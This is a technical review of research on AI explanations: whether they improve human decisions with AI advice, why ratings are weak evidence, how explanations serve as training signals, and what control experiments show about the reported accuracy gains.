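Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly reported benefits from explanations when the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In such a case, anything that persuades people to follow the AI raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

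Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a stricter comparison than the recommendation alone. Other groups also saw explanations, which were words highlighted by LIME or passages chosen by a human expert for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions.

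On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. The expert's explanations did no better than LIME's, so poor highlights can't be the only reason for the lack of improvement.

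The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most participants could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

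### Seeing how the model works

An explanation might mislead people because it misdescribes the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight features, but its rounded predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in all conditions.

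In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

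Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Two later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. The explanation in these experiments was perfectly faithful, so the failure shows that faithfulness alone does not help people catch errors.

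### Meta-analyses and medical reviews

Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, agree that explanations add little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles on classification tasks. AI support with explanations was associated with better performance than no help, but the gain over AI support without explanations was small in comparisons involving 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average may be too favorable. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

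*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations, according to the abstract reposted by The Living Library. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, but it shows that the gain from teamwork that Bansal and colleagues observed is not typical.

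Two 2026 reviews of medical studies seem to conflict. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

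The choice of baseline may account for much of this gap. The imaging review mostly relies on comparing doctors before and after they received help. In one example, scores rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when neurosurgeons received AI assistance that included heatmaps. Such a comparison can't show whether the heatmaps added anything beyond the predictions.

### Doctors and language models

Language models can give fluent reasons and references for an answer, which might help doctors check it or might only make it more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, summarizes several relevant studies. In one, by Umerenkov and colleagues, physicians agreed more with the diagnoses they were shown when these came with written explanations, although the explanations contained a nontrivial number of errors. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically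 biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied the citations that a system presents as grounds for its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and they were allowed to change their own answer.

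Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the paper's counts imply that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. Whether they accepted it depended strongly on how they judged the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
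| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When citations seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is few cases, and the researchers did not randomize whether the citations seemed supportive. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read the cited passages more generously. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show how much the citations changed decisions beyond the effect of the answer alone.

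Supportive citations were a useful sign that an answer was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Relying on these citations was therefore reasonable, but it gave the physicians little protection when a wrong answer came with a relevant-looking source.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

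Many studies ask people whether they trust an AI or find its explanations satisfying. This is easier than measuring their decisions, but the two methods often lead to different conclusions.

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for their food task. One showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredients. Yet 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, so preference was a poor guide here to which explanation helped people catch errors.

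A separate group of 183 people only had to predict what the AI would decide. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and most of them preferred the similar plates. The prediction task therefore did not reveal the difference in error detection, and it reversed the preferences. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task makes people study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them.

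Even asking participants to think aloud may change the result. When 11 people did the real food task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as participants did in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and performance. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who received one version of the expert's explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

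A rise in trust isn't necessarily good, either. The review of decision support for clinicians includes studies in which explanations rightly lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong. These explanations would seem to have failed if they were judged by average trust scores.

Another pitfall is to compare a new explanation only with no explanation, since people might respond well to any message. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. During practice, an assistant recommended moves with no explanation, an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or a useful one that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and rook at once. Participants then solved puzzles without help.

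The average test scores, which were higher for quicker solutions with fewer moves, were 0.110 without explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.129 with useful ones. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

Shymanski and colleagues also expected empty explanations to be more satisfying than none. They claim this in their abstract, but their data do not support it. The performance result is also uncertain because they excluded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

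The study suggests that explanations may be more useful for teaching people than for advising them on a single decision. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay more attention to such learning.

Preferences can also reflect what people already believe about the task. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best saliency maps for animal photographs. Their choices correlated with the features they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. In a pilot study, the methods' different drawing styles had confused respondents, so the researchers had to convert the maps to a common format before comparing the methods. Stefanowski recommends such pilots and warns against relying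 on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

The same caution applies to developers' opinions. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, about half of whom had used explanations to debug models. About 76% said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The paper also cites work by Kaur and colleagues, who found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused.

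Automatic tests give some reason to doubt that explanations reliably reveal faults. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations only sometimes exposed misleading features in five image classification tasks. In another study, on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, two of six methods revealed such features well. But these tests measure the explanations themselves. A direct test of debugging would count how many faults developers find and fix with and without explanations.

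### Should explanations be convincing?

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should not judge explanation methods by plausibility or optimize them for it. Their main concern is "misleading explanations", their term for plausible explanations of wrong predictions. A method that makes all its explanations more convincing also makes the wrong predictions more convincing.

They prove that if people accept predictions according to how plausible the explanations are, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is right, people with AI can't outperform the better of the two alone. A simplified calculation shows why. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the person's accuracy, r₁ the share of correct predictions the person accepts, and r₀ the share of wrong ones. If people decide for themselves whenever they reject a prediction, and are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong,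 their combined accuracy is

a × r₁ + h × [a(1 − r₁) + (1 − a)(1 − r₀)]

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. If the person accepts 60% of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, their decisions are right 76% of the time. More convincing explanations might raise acceptance to 90% and accuracy to 79%, but accepting every prediction would only match the AI's 80%. If the person instead accepts 90% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy reaches 84.6%, which is higher than the AI's because the person accepts correct predictions more often than wrong ones.

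In practice, people have other reasons to reject a prediction. Even without explanations, participants in Bansal and colleagues' study who had the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people, presumably by using their own knowledge and the AI's confidence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and that real users don't just accept or reject advice. The theorem shows that uniformly convincing explanations can't produce this gain by themselves, but they don't necessarily prevent it.

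Jin and colleagues also reanalyzed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 scans. The doctors made an initial judgment, saw the AI's prediction with a heatmap, and made a final decision. They rated the heatmap's plausibility at 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the AI, and at 3.82 when it didn't. After adjusting for the difficulty of the scans, the researchers conclude that plausible explanations increase agreement with the AI. But a doctor who had already reached the AI's diagnosis would probably find its heatmap more sensible, so the direction of the effect remains unclear. The randomized comparison by Bansal and colleagues is stronger evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong advice.

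Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features can make an explanation understandable, but deny that they are necessary. They are responding to the usual defense of plausibility, which is that an explanation must be understood to help anyone, and people understand explanations more easily when these match what they know. In Jin and colleagues' example, a classifier identifies a bee from the flower next to it. A heatmap over the flower is puzzling on its own, but a short text stating that the classifier used the flower lets people see how it reasoned and that the reasoning is bad. Likewise, a radiologist can understand a heatmap that marks the hospital tag, even if it looks absurd.

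The experiments support the demand that explanations be understandable. In the apartment study, people who saw all the numbers in the eight-feature model made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups that had a model. In the chess study, people learned more when the explanation named the tactic than when it was an empty phrase. But understanding wasn't enough in the apartment study, since people who could predict the two-feature model's output well were still worse at correcting its large mistake.

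None of this justifies rewarding explanations for being convincing regardless of whether the prediction is right. The similar plates in the food study were useful because people could compare them with the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the plates it showed made the mistake visible. Jin and colleagues propose using plausibility in this way, as a signal that should be high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones. They also want users to know how often a system gives plausible explanations for wrong predictions, as well as its error rate.

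## How explanations are used in training and what gains are reported

Explanations can also enter a model's training, as the doctors' outlines of the lungs did in the X-ray example.

### Target, input or prior

Hase and Bansal classify explanations used in training as targets, inputs or priors. One of the datasets they use, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second follows from the first. In one pair, the first sentence describes a baby who wants to play with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral", and a person explained it by writing that not all babies are blonde.

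If the explanation is a target, the model learns to output both the label and the sentence about blonde babies. If it is an input, the model receives it. For example, a program could look up this explanation when a new item mentions a baby's hair and pass both to the classifier. If it is a prior, like the doctors' outlines, the classifier does not take it as input or output it. Instead, it influences which models training can arrive at by penalizing some parameter settings more than others.

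The same information can sometimes serve in more than one role. For example, in a regression with a single slope, a teacher can move the fitted slope to any value either by adding one data point with a suitable label or by changing the prior. In practice, some roles have worked better than others. Hase and Bansal report that none of the earlier studies that used written explanations as targets improved accuracy on the task, although the models learned to write coherent explanations.

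### The explanation-guided objective

Many methods for images use explanations as a prior. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compare several of them, which all minimize a sum of this form:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ × L_expl(a(x), r)

L_pred is the usual prediction loss, which is high when the output f(x) is far from the label y. L_expl compares a(x), the model's own attribution map for the image, with the rationale r, such as a box a person drew around the object. The weight λ sets how much the explanation matters, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The procedure recomputes the map throughout training and adjusts the parameters to improve both the prediction and the map.

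Rao and colleagues tested four versions of L_expl:

- The L1 loss penalizes every difference between the map and the box, so it pushes the map to fill the box evenly.
- The cross-entropy loss rewards high scores inside the box and ignores the rest of the image, so it doesn't directly discourage shortcuts in the background.
- The RRR* loss penalizes scores outside the box and leaves the inside alone.
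- The energy loss rewards a large share of positive attribution inside the box. If the positive scores add up to 10 and those inside the box to 7, the share is 0.7.

The choice of loss matters because a box around a bird also contains some background, which the L1 loss pushes the model to highlight. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the maps from the energy loss stayed about as well placed, while those from the L1 loss became markedly worse. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) also allows for coarse boxes, which radiologists drew on chest X-rays. Its loss uses only the top half of the saliency scores and doesn't require the map to cover the whole box.

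### What the gradient penalty does

The RRR* loss generalizes the method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). An expert marks the features of an example that should not affect the prediction. The training procedure then computes the slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to each marked feature, squares it and adds the result to the loss. Ross and colleagues shrink the slopes of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because even a relevant feature should have a small slope when the example is far from the model's decision boundary.

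A linear model shows what such a penalty does. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predict pneumonia, where x₁ measures the cloudiness of the lungs and x₂ the hospital tag. The slope with respect to x₂ is w₂ for every film, so marking the tag as irrelevant adds λw₂² to the loss. Suppose that the label and both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be the features' correlations with the label, and ρ their correlation with each other. Setting the derivatives of the mean squared error plus λw₂² to zero gives

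w₂ = (c₂ − ρc₁) / (1 + λ − ρ²)

w₁ = c₁ − ρw₂

A larger λ shrinks the weight on the tag and, if ρ is positive, increases the weight on the lungs, which partly compensates. In this example, c₁ is 0.6, c₂ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.48. At the new hospital, the tag is unrelated to both pneumonia and the lungs. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| λ | Weight of lungs | Weight of tag | Error, original hospitals | Error, new hospital |
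|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The penalty works as intended, but the error at the original hospitals more than doubles because the tag was informative there. In a study that tested only on films from those hospitals, the explanations would appear to have made the model worse. If the lungs and the tag each predicted the label perfectly in training, however, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well, and even a tiny penalty would put all the weight on the lungs without reducing accuracy.

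For a two-class logistic classifier, the slope in Ross and colleagues' actual penalty is w₂(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by using the tag less or by making less confident predictions. If λ is too large, accuracy falls to chance. Researchers can't choose λ by accuracy on held-out data that contain the same shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend a value at which the prediction loss and the penalty are about equal.

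They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. The same kind of network scored 96% in testing when trained on digits without squares, and penalizing the slopes at the squares raised test accuracy to that level. In a simpler experiment, two rules fitted the training images equally well, and annotating 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other.

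### Editing the training data

Researchers can also use a rationale to change the training examples, which requires no attribution map. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* distinguishes this approach from penalties on the map. For each image, researchers can add a copy that shows only the region marked by the rationale and keeps the original label, or a copy without that region, on which the model should be uncertain.

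The two approaches can have different effects. In the linear example, showing only the lungs means setting the tag feature to 0. The model's output for such a copy doesn't depend on w₂, so training on the copies improves predictions made without the tag but doesn't penalize using the tag when it is present. Even if the copies count far more in training than the original films, the tag's weight falls only from 0.67 to 0.51, and the error at the new hospital is still 0.90. Pasting a random tag onto each copy works better because this adds w₂² to the mean squared error, the same term as in the gradient penalty.

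Ross and colleagues penalized the use of marked features instead of removing them, because experts' marks may be imprecise. The model can still use a marked feature if doing so reduces the prediction loss enough.

The edits can also come from the model's own attributions instead of a person's rationale. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, want a classifier that recognizes a swan by its head to recognize it by its neck and wings too. Their method, SS-CA, works as follows:

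1. Choose a class that the model might confuse with the right one, such as coot for a photograph of a goose.
2. Divide the image into regions, and repeatedly select the region whose removal most favors the wrong class.
3. Replace the selected regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-colored versions of the image.
4. Keep the edited image only if the model's lead for the right class shrinks but the right class still wins.
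5. Train on the original and the edited image, both with the original label.

SS-CA hides the evidence the model relies on most, even if that evidence is legitimate, whereas the X-ray edits hide what a doctor considers irrelevant.

### Written rationales and reasoning traces

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word can depend only on the text before it. If a model learns to write its answer before its rationale, the rationale it writes can't influence that answer. The rationale then serves only as a training signal, and a user can stop the model after the answer without losing accuracy.

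If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it computes the answer from both the question and the written trace. The trace can store intermediate results, such as a subtotal, and a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers. An accuracy gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the model and the reasoning it writes at test time. To find out whether the training improved the model itself, researchers would also have to test it without a trace, or compare it with a model that can do as much computation per question.

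Producing text at test time also makes a model slower. *MEGL*, which uses written and visual explanations to train an image classifier, compares this classifier with a large model that writes an explanation along with its answer. The large model needed 356 milliseconds per image and the MEGL classifier needed 12, because the classifier has far fewer parameters and doesn't need to write anything. On 4,790 photographs of objects, training the large model to write explanations raised its accuracy only from 82.20% to 82.33%. On 11,511 photographs of actions, the same training raised its accuracy from 85.95% to 87.89%.

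*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training language models on rationales sometimes lowers their performance but can also make them more reliable. The gains in reliability and performance rise and fall together, and both depend on how difficult the task is.

### Reported gains

Among these image methods, SS-CA produced the largest recent gain on a large dataset. Its ImageNet test used 1.28 million training images and three networks, including the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures.

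In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use the full explanation-guided objective without human rationales. In their method, ALIGN, a second network learns to mark the regions the classifier needs, and the classifier learns to match its saliency maps to these marks. They tested it on VLCS, about 25,000 photographs from four sources, and on Terra Incognita, about 11,000 wildlife photographs from four locations. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, on test images similar to the training images.

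| Method | Test | Ordinary training | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-CA | ImageNet, CLIP encoder | 71.44 | 77.14 |
| SS-CA | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 79.01 | 78.93 |
| ALIGN | VLCS, VOC2007 photographs | 85.35 | 86.91 |
| ALIGN | VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 80.80 | 80.23 |
| ALIGN | Terra Incognita, location 38 | 77.89 | 83.62 |
| ALIGN | Terra Incognita, location 43 | 76.35 | 72.47 |
| MEGL | Object photographs, vision transformer | 78.58 | 83.17 |
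| MEGL | Object photographs, ResNet18 | 72.65 | 74.13 |

Most of the 5.70 points that SS-CA added to CLIP's accuracy came from how it fills the regions rather than from choosing the right ones. With the attribution-guided regions but without the special filling, accuracy rose by 0.91 points to 72.35%. The filling added the other 4.79 points.

ALIGN improved accuracy on six of the eight sets of photographs. On VOC2007, a variant that used pixel brightness instead of the learned marks reached 86.90%, almost the same as ALIGN, though it did worse on LabelMe. In *MEGL*'s comparison on object photographs, ResNet18 was less accurate with three of four earlier explanation-guided methods than with ordinary training.

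Results are often better when the test data differ from the training data, as in the linear example. Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between accuracy and well-placed maps on ordinary photographs, where the background is as useful in the test as in training. They also used Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. In the test images, either kind of bird may appear in either place. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

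Even under such a shift, gains aren't guaranteed. Hong and colleagues trained models on each source in VLCS and tested them on the other three. ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of the 12 cases. In tests on Caltech101, ALIGN raised accuracy from 90.04% to 96.63% for models trained on LabelMe, but lowered it from 73.37% to 65.77% for models trained on SUN09.

The quality of the rationale can matter too. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), replacing automatic rationales with human ones raised accuracy on SUN09 photographs from 39.04% to 45.44%. But switching from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad while keeping the automatic rationales raised accuracy to 44.50%, so most of the improvement was available without human rationales. On medical images, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found that guidance made the maps match the annotated regions better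 for all four networks tested, while classification improved for three and became slightly worse for one.

### When explanations add information

Hase and Bansal designed an artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each item is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on which of two integers occurs more often. The first two numbers in the sequence determine which integers to compare. In one example, the first number is 962, which stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number is 1, which selects the first pair, and the label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s.

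The explanation for this item lists 962 and its four integers. For each new sequence, a retrieval program looks up explanations of training items and adds them to the language model's input. During training, the model never receives an item's own explanation, since new items won't have one.

With 5,000 training sequences, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 95% with them. Training on ten times as many sequences (50,000) without explanations raised accuracy to only 87.11%.

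The same method produced no significant gain on three real datasets, e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. In the last two, the model must name the relation between two things in a sentence. The differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, whereas doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 sentences raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 1.28 points. SemEval and TACRED had only 203 and 169 explanations, which may have been too few, but e-SNLI had one for each of its 549,367 training items.

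Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation can help only if it lets the model infer something relevant that it can't infer as well from the input alone. When they reduced the number of different integer pairs in the artificial task, the model learned which integers to compare without being told, and did as well as if it had been. A model that has already learned that not all babies are blonde may likewise gain little from an explanation stating this.

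For explanations to help, an explanation of one item must also be relevant to others, and the retrieval program must be able to find it. Without the number that links sequences to explanations, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The retrieval program and the classifier must also work reasonably well before researchers train them together.

Finally, the model must be able to interpret the explanation. Hase and Bansal made the relevant pair and the irrelevant pair always point to the same label in training, but not in the test. Even with the right explanations in the input, the model did not learn to rely on the relevant pair over the irrelevant one. The gradient penalty succeeded in a similar situation on Decoy MNIST because the researchers had built the meaning of the marks into the loss. Hase and Bansal's model had to learn from the data what its explanations meant, and both pairs predicted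 the label equally well in training.

These experiments used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Hase and Bansal expected better models to need fewer explanations, because they have already learned more, but also to make better use of the ones they receive.

### Better models as progress in explainability

Some of these gains can reasonably be counted as progress in explainability. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* points out that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Ross and colleagues complain that tools such as LIME reveal such faults but can't correct them. Training with explanations can correct them, and an explanation that exposes a fault and leads to its repair is clearly useful.

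On Decoy MNIST, for example, low test accuracy showed that the network had a problem but didn't identify the cause. For one image of a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, both LIME and the gradients highlighted the gray square. Penalizing the use of the squares then raised accuracy by about 40 points. This gain is also evidence that the explanation was right, since the penalty would be unlikely to have helped so much if the network had not been using the squares.

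*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do, though it also accepts exploratory work that has no immediate practical results. On this view, a more accurate model is a legitimate result of explainability research, and accuracy is much easier to measure than understanding.

The argument is most convincing when an explanation of the model helps find the fault. Ross and colleagues also tested a version without expert marks. They trained a network, recorded which pixels had the largest gradients, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this restored normal accuracy, so the first network's explanations were enough to guide the repair.

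The argument is weaker for the bird photographs, because nobody needed to examine a model to draw boxes around the birds. The attribution map was still used in training, because the loss compared it with the boxes. If the map had been unrelated to what the network used, correcting it should not have made the network rely more on the birds. But a penalty on gradients can improve accuracy whichever features it applies to. Ross and colleagues note that marking every input as irrelevant, which makes the model less sensitive to all of them, can help on its own.

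## Control experiments on why accuracy improved

Researchers test whether the content of the explanations caused an accuracy gain by training another model with control explanations, which may be random, shuffled or irrelevant. They keep the loss, the weight λ, the number of annotated examples and the length of training the same.

The comparison also needs a model with ordinary training, because the control itself can lower accuracy. In the X-ray example, the doctors' outlines raised accuracy from 85% to 88%. If random outlines leave accuracy at 85%, the position of the doctors' outlines accounts for the whole gain. If random outlines lower accuracy to 82%, the doctors' outlines beat the control by 6 points, but half of that gap exists because the random outlines made the model worse.

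The control must also remove the information in the doctors' outlines. Random outlines do this. Swapping outlines between patients would remove little, because the lungs are in about the same place on every film, and inverted outlines, which mark everything except the lungs, still contain everything the doctors drew.

The main alternative explanation for an accuracy gain is regularization, meaning any change to training that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Many extra tasks and penalties do this. Regularization improves accuracy on new data if the model would otherwise have learned patterns that don't hold there.

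### Random cues for questions about photographs

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "Is this food sweet?", and chooses an answer. Models often guess from the wording of the question. This guessing scores poorly on the dataset VQA-CPv2 because its answer frequencies differ between training and test. For yes-or-no questions, the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

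Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both start from a trained network called UpDn, which divides the photograph into regions, and both measure how sensitive an answer is to each region. HINT penalizes the network for ranking the regions differently from people, using human attention maps that are available for 9% of the training questions. SCR takes the important regions from people's written explanations. It penalizes the network if the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that matters most for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one.

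Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with control cues. The irrelevant cues were inverted human scores, and the random cues were random numbers, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 |
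| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 |

All versions were significantly better than UpDn, but tests among the versions of each method found no significant differences (p-values of 0.3 or more). Such tests can't prove that two versions are equal, but the differences were at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of about 8 points over UpDn. HINT with human cues and HINT with control cues were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions.

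The fall in training accuracy suggests regularization. A model that fits the training answers less closely relies less on "no" being common in training, which helps when "yes" is common in testing. For example, if "no" were right for 30% of the test questions, a model that always answered "no" would score 30%, while one that guessed at random would score about 50% without using the photograph. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and fixed random cues raised it to 66.9%. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, a related dataset without the shift in answers.

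Shrestha and colleagues then removed the cues altogether and added a penalty that trains the network to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. When they applied this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions, test accuracy rose to 48.9%, slightly higher than HINT's accuracy with human cues.

The penalty contains no information about the photographs. If an answer is right with probability q, the score that minimizes the combined loss is q/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 1 halves every score and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from how the penalty disturbs training, not from the scores that minimize the loss. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the training frequencies, which fits the results but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

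The human cues had some effect on grounding, which is how far the network bases its answers on the relevant regions. With human cues, the correlation between HINT's sensitivities and human attention was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for UpDn and about 0.05 for HINT with random cues. Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often a correct answer was improperly grounded, meaning that the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones. This still happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR, though both figures were lower than with control cues.

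Although SCR's totals were equal, it scored higher with human cues than with random ones on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers (48.0% against 45.1%), and lower on yes-or-no questions (70.3% against 74.7%). These differences may be due to chance, since the significance tests covered only the totals, but human cues may have helped on the questions that depend more on the photograph.

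### Human cues that beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded with a method that passes the same test. VisFIS uses human cues in four ways. It trains the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain without them, to be insensitive to unimportant regions, and to match its attributions to the cues. The researchers tested it on three datasets, each with a test set similar to the training data and another with shifted answer frequencies. These are accuracies in percent:

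| Dataset and test | No cues | Human cues | Random cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, similar | 71.4 | 72.8 | 69.7 |
| CLEVR-XAI, shifted | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA, similar | 51.8 | 54.8 | 49.8 |
| GQA, shifted | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT, similar | 37.5 | 38.8 | 37.2 |
| VQA-HAT, shifted | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

Random cues lowered accuracy on all six tests, and human cues raised it. The gains on test data similar to the training data are especially informative because forgetting the training frequencies alone should not improve accuracy there.

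The 10.5-point gap between human and random cues on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test overstates the benefit of human cues, because random cues lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Training the network to answer from randomly chosen regions, with no information about which ones mattered, raised accuracy by 2.3 points, so the human cues account for about 4.7 of the remaining 7.0 points. In the same comparison, HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on training without cues.

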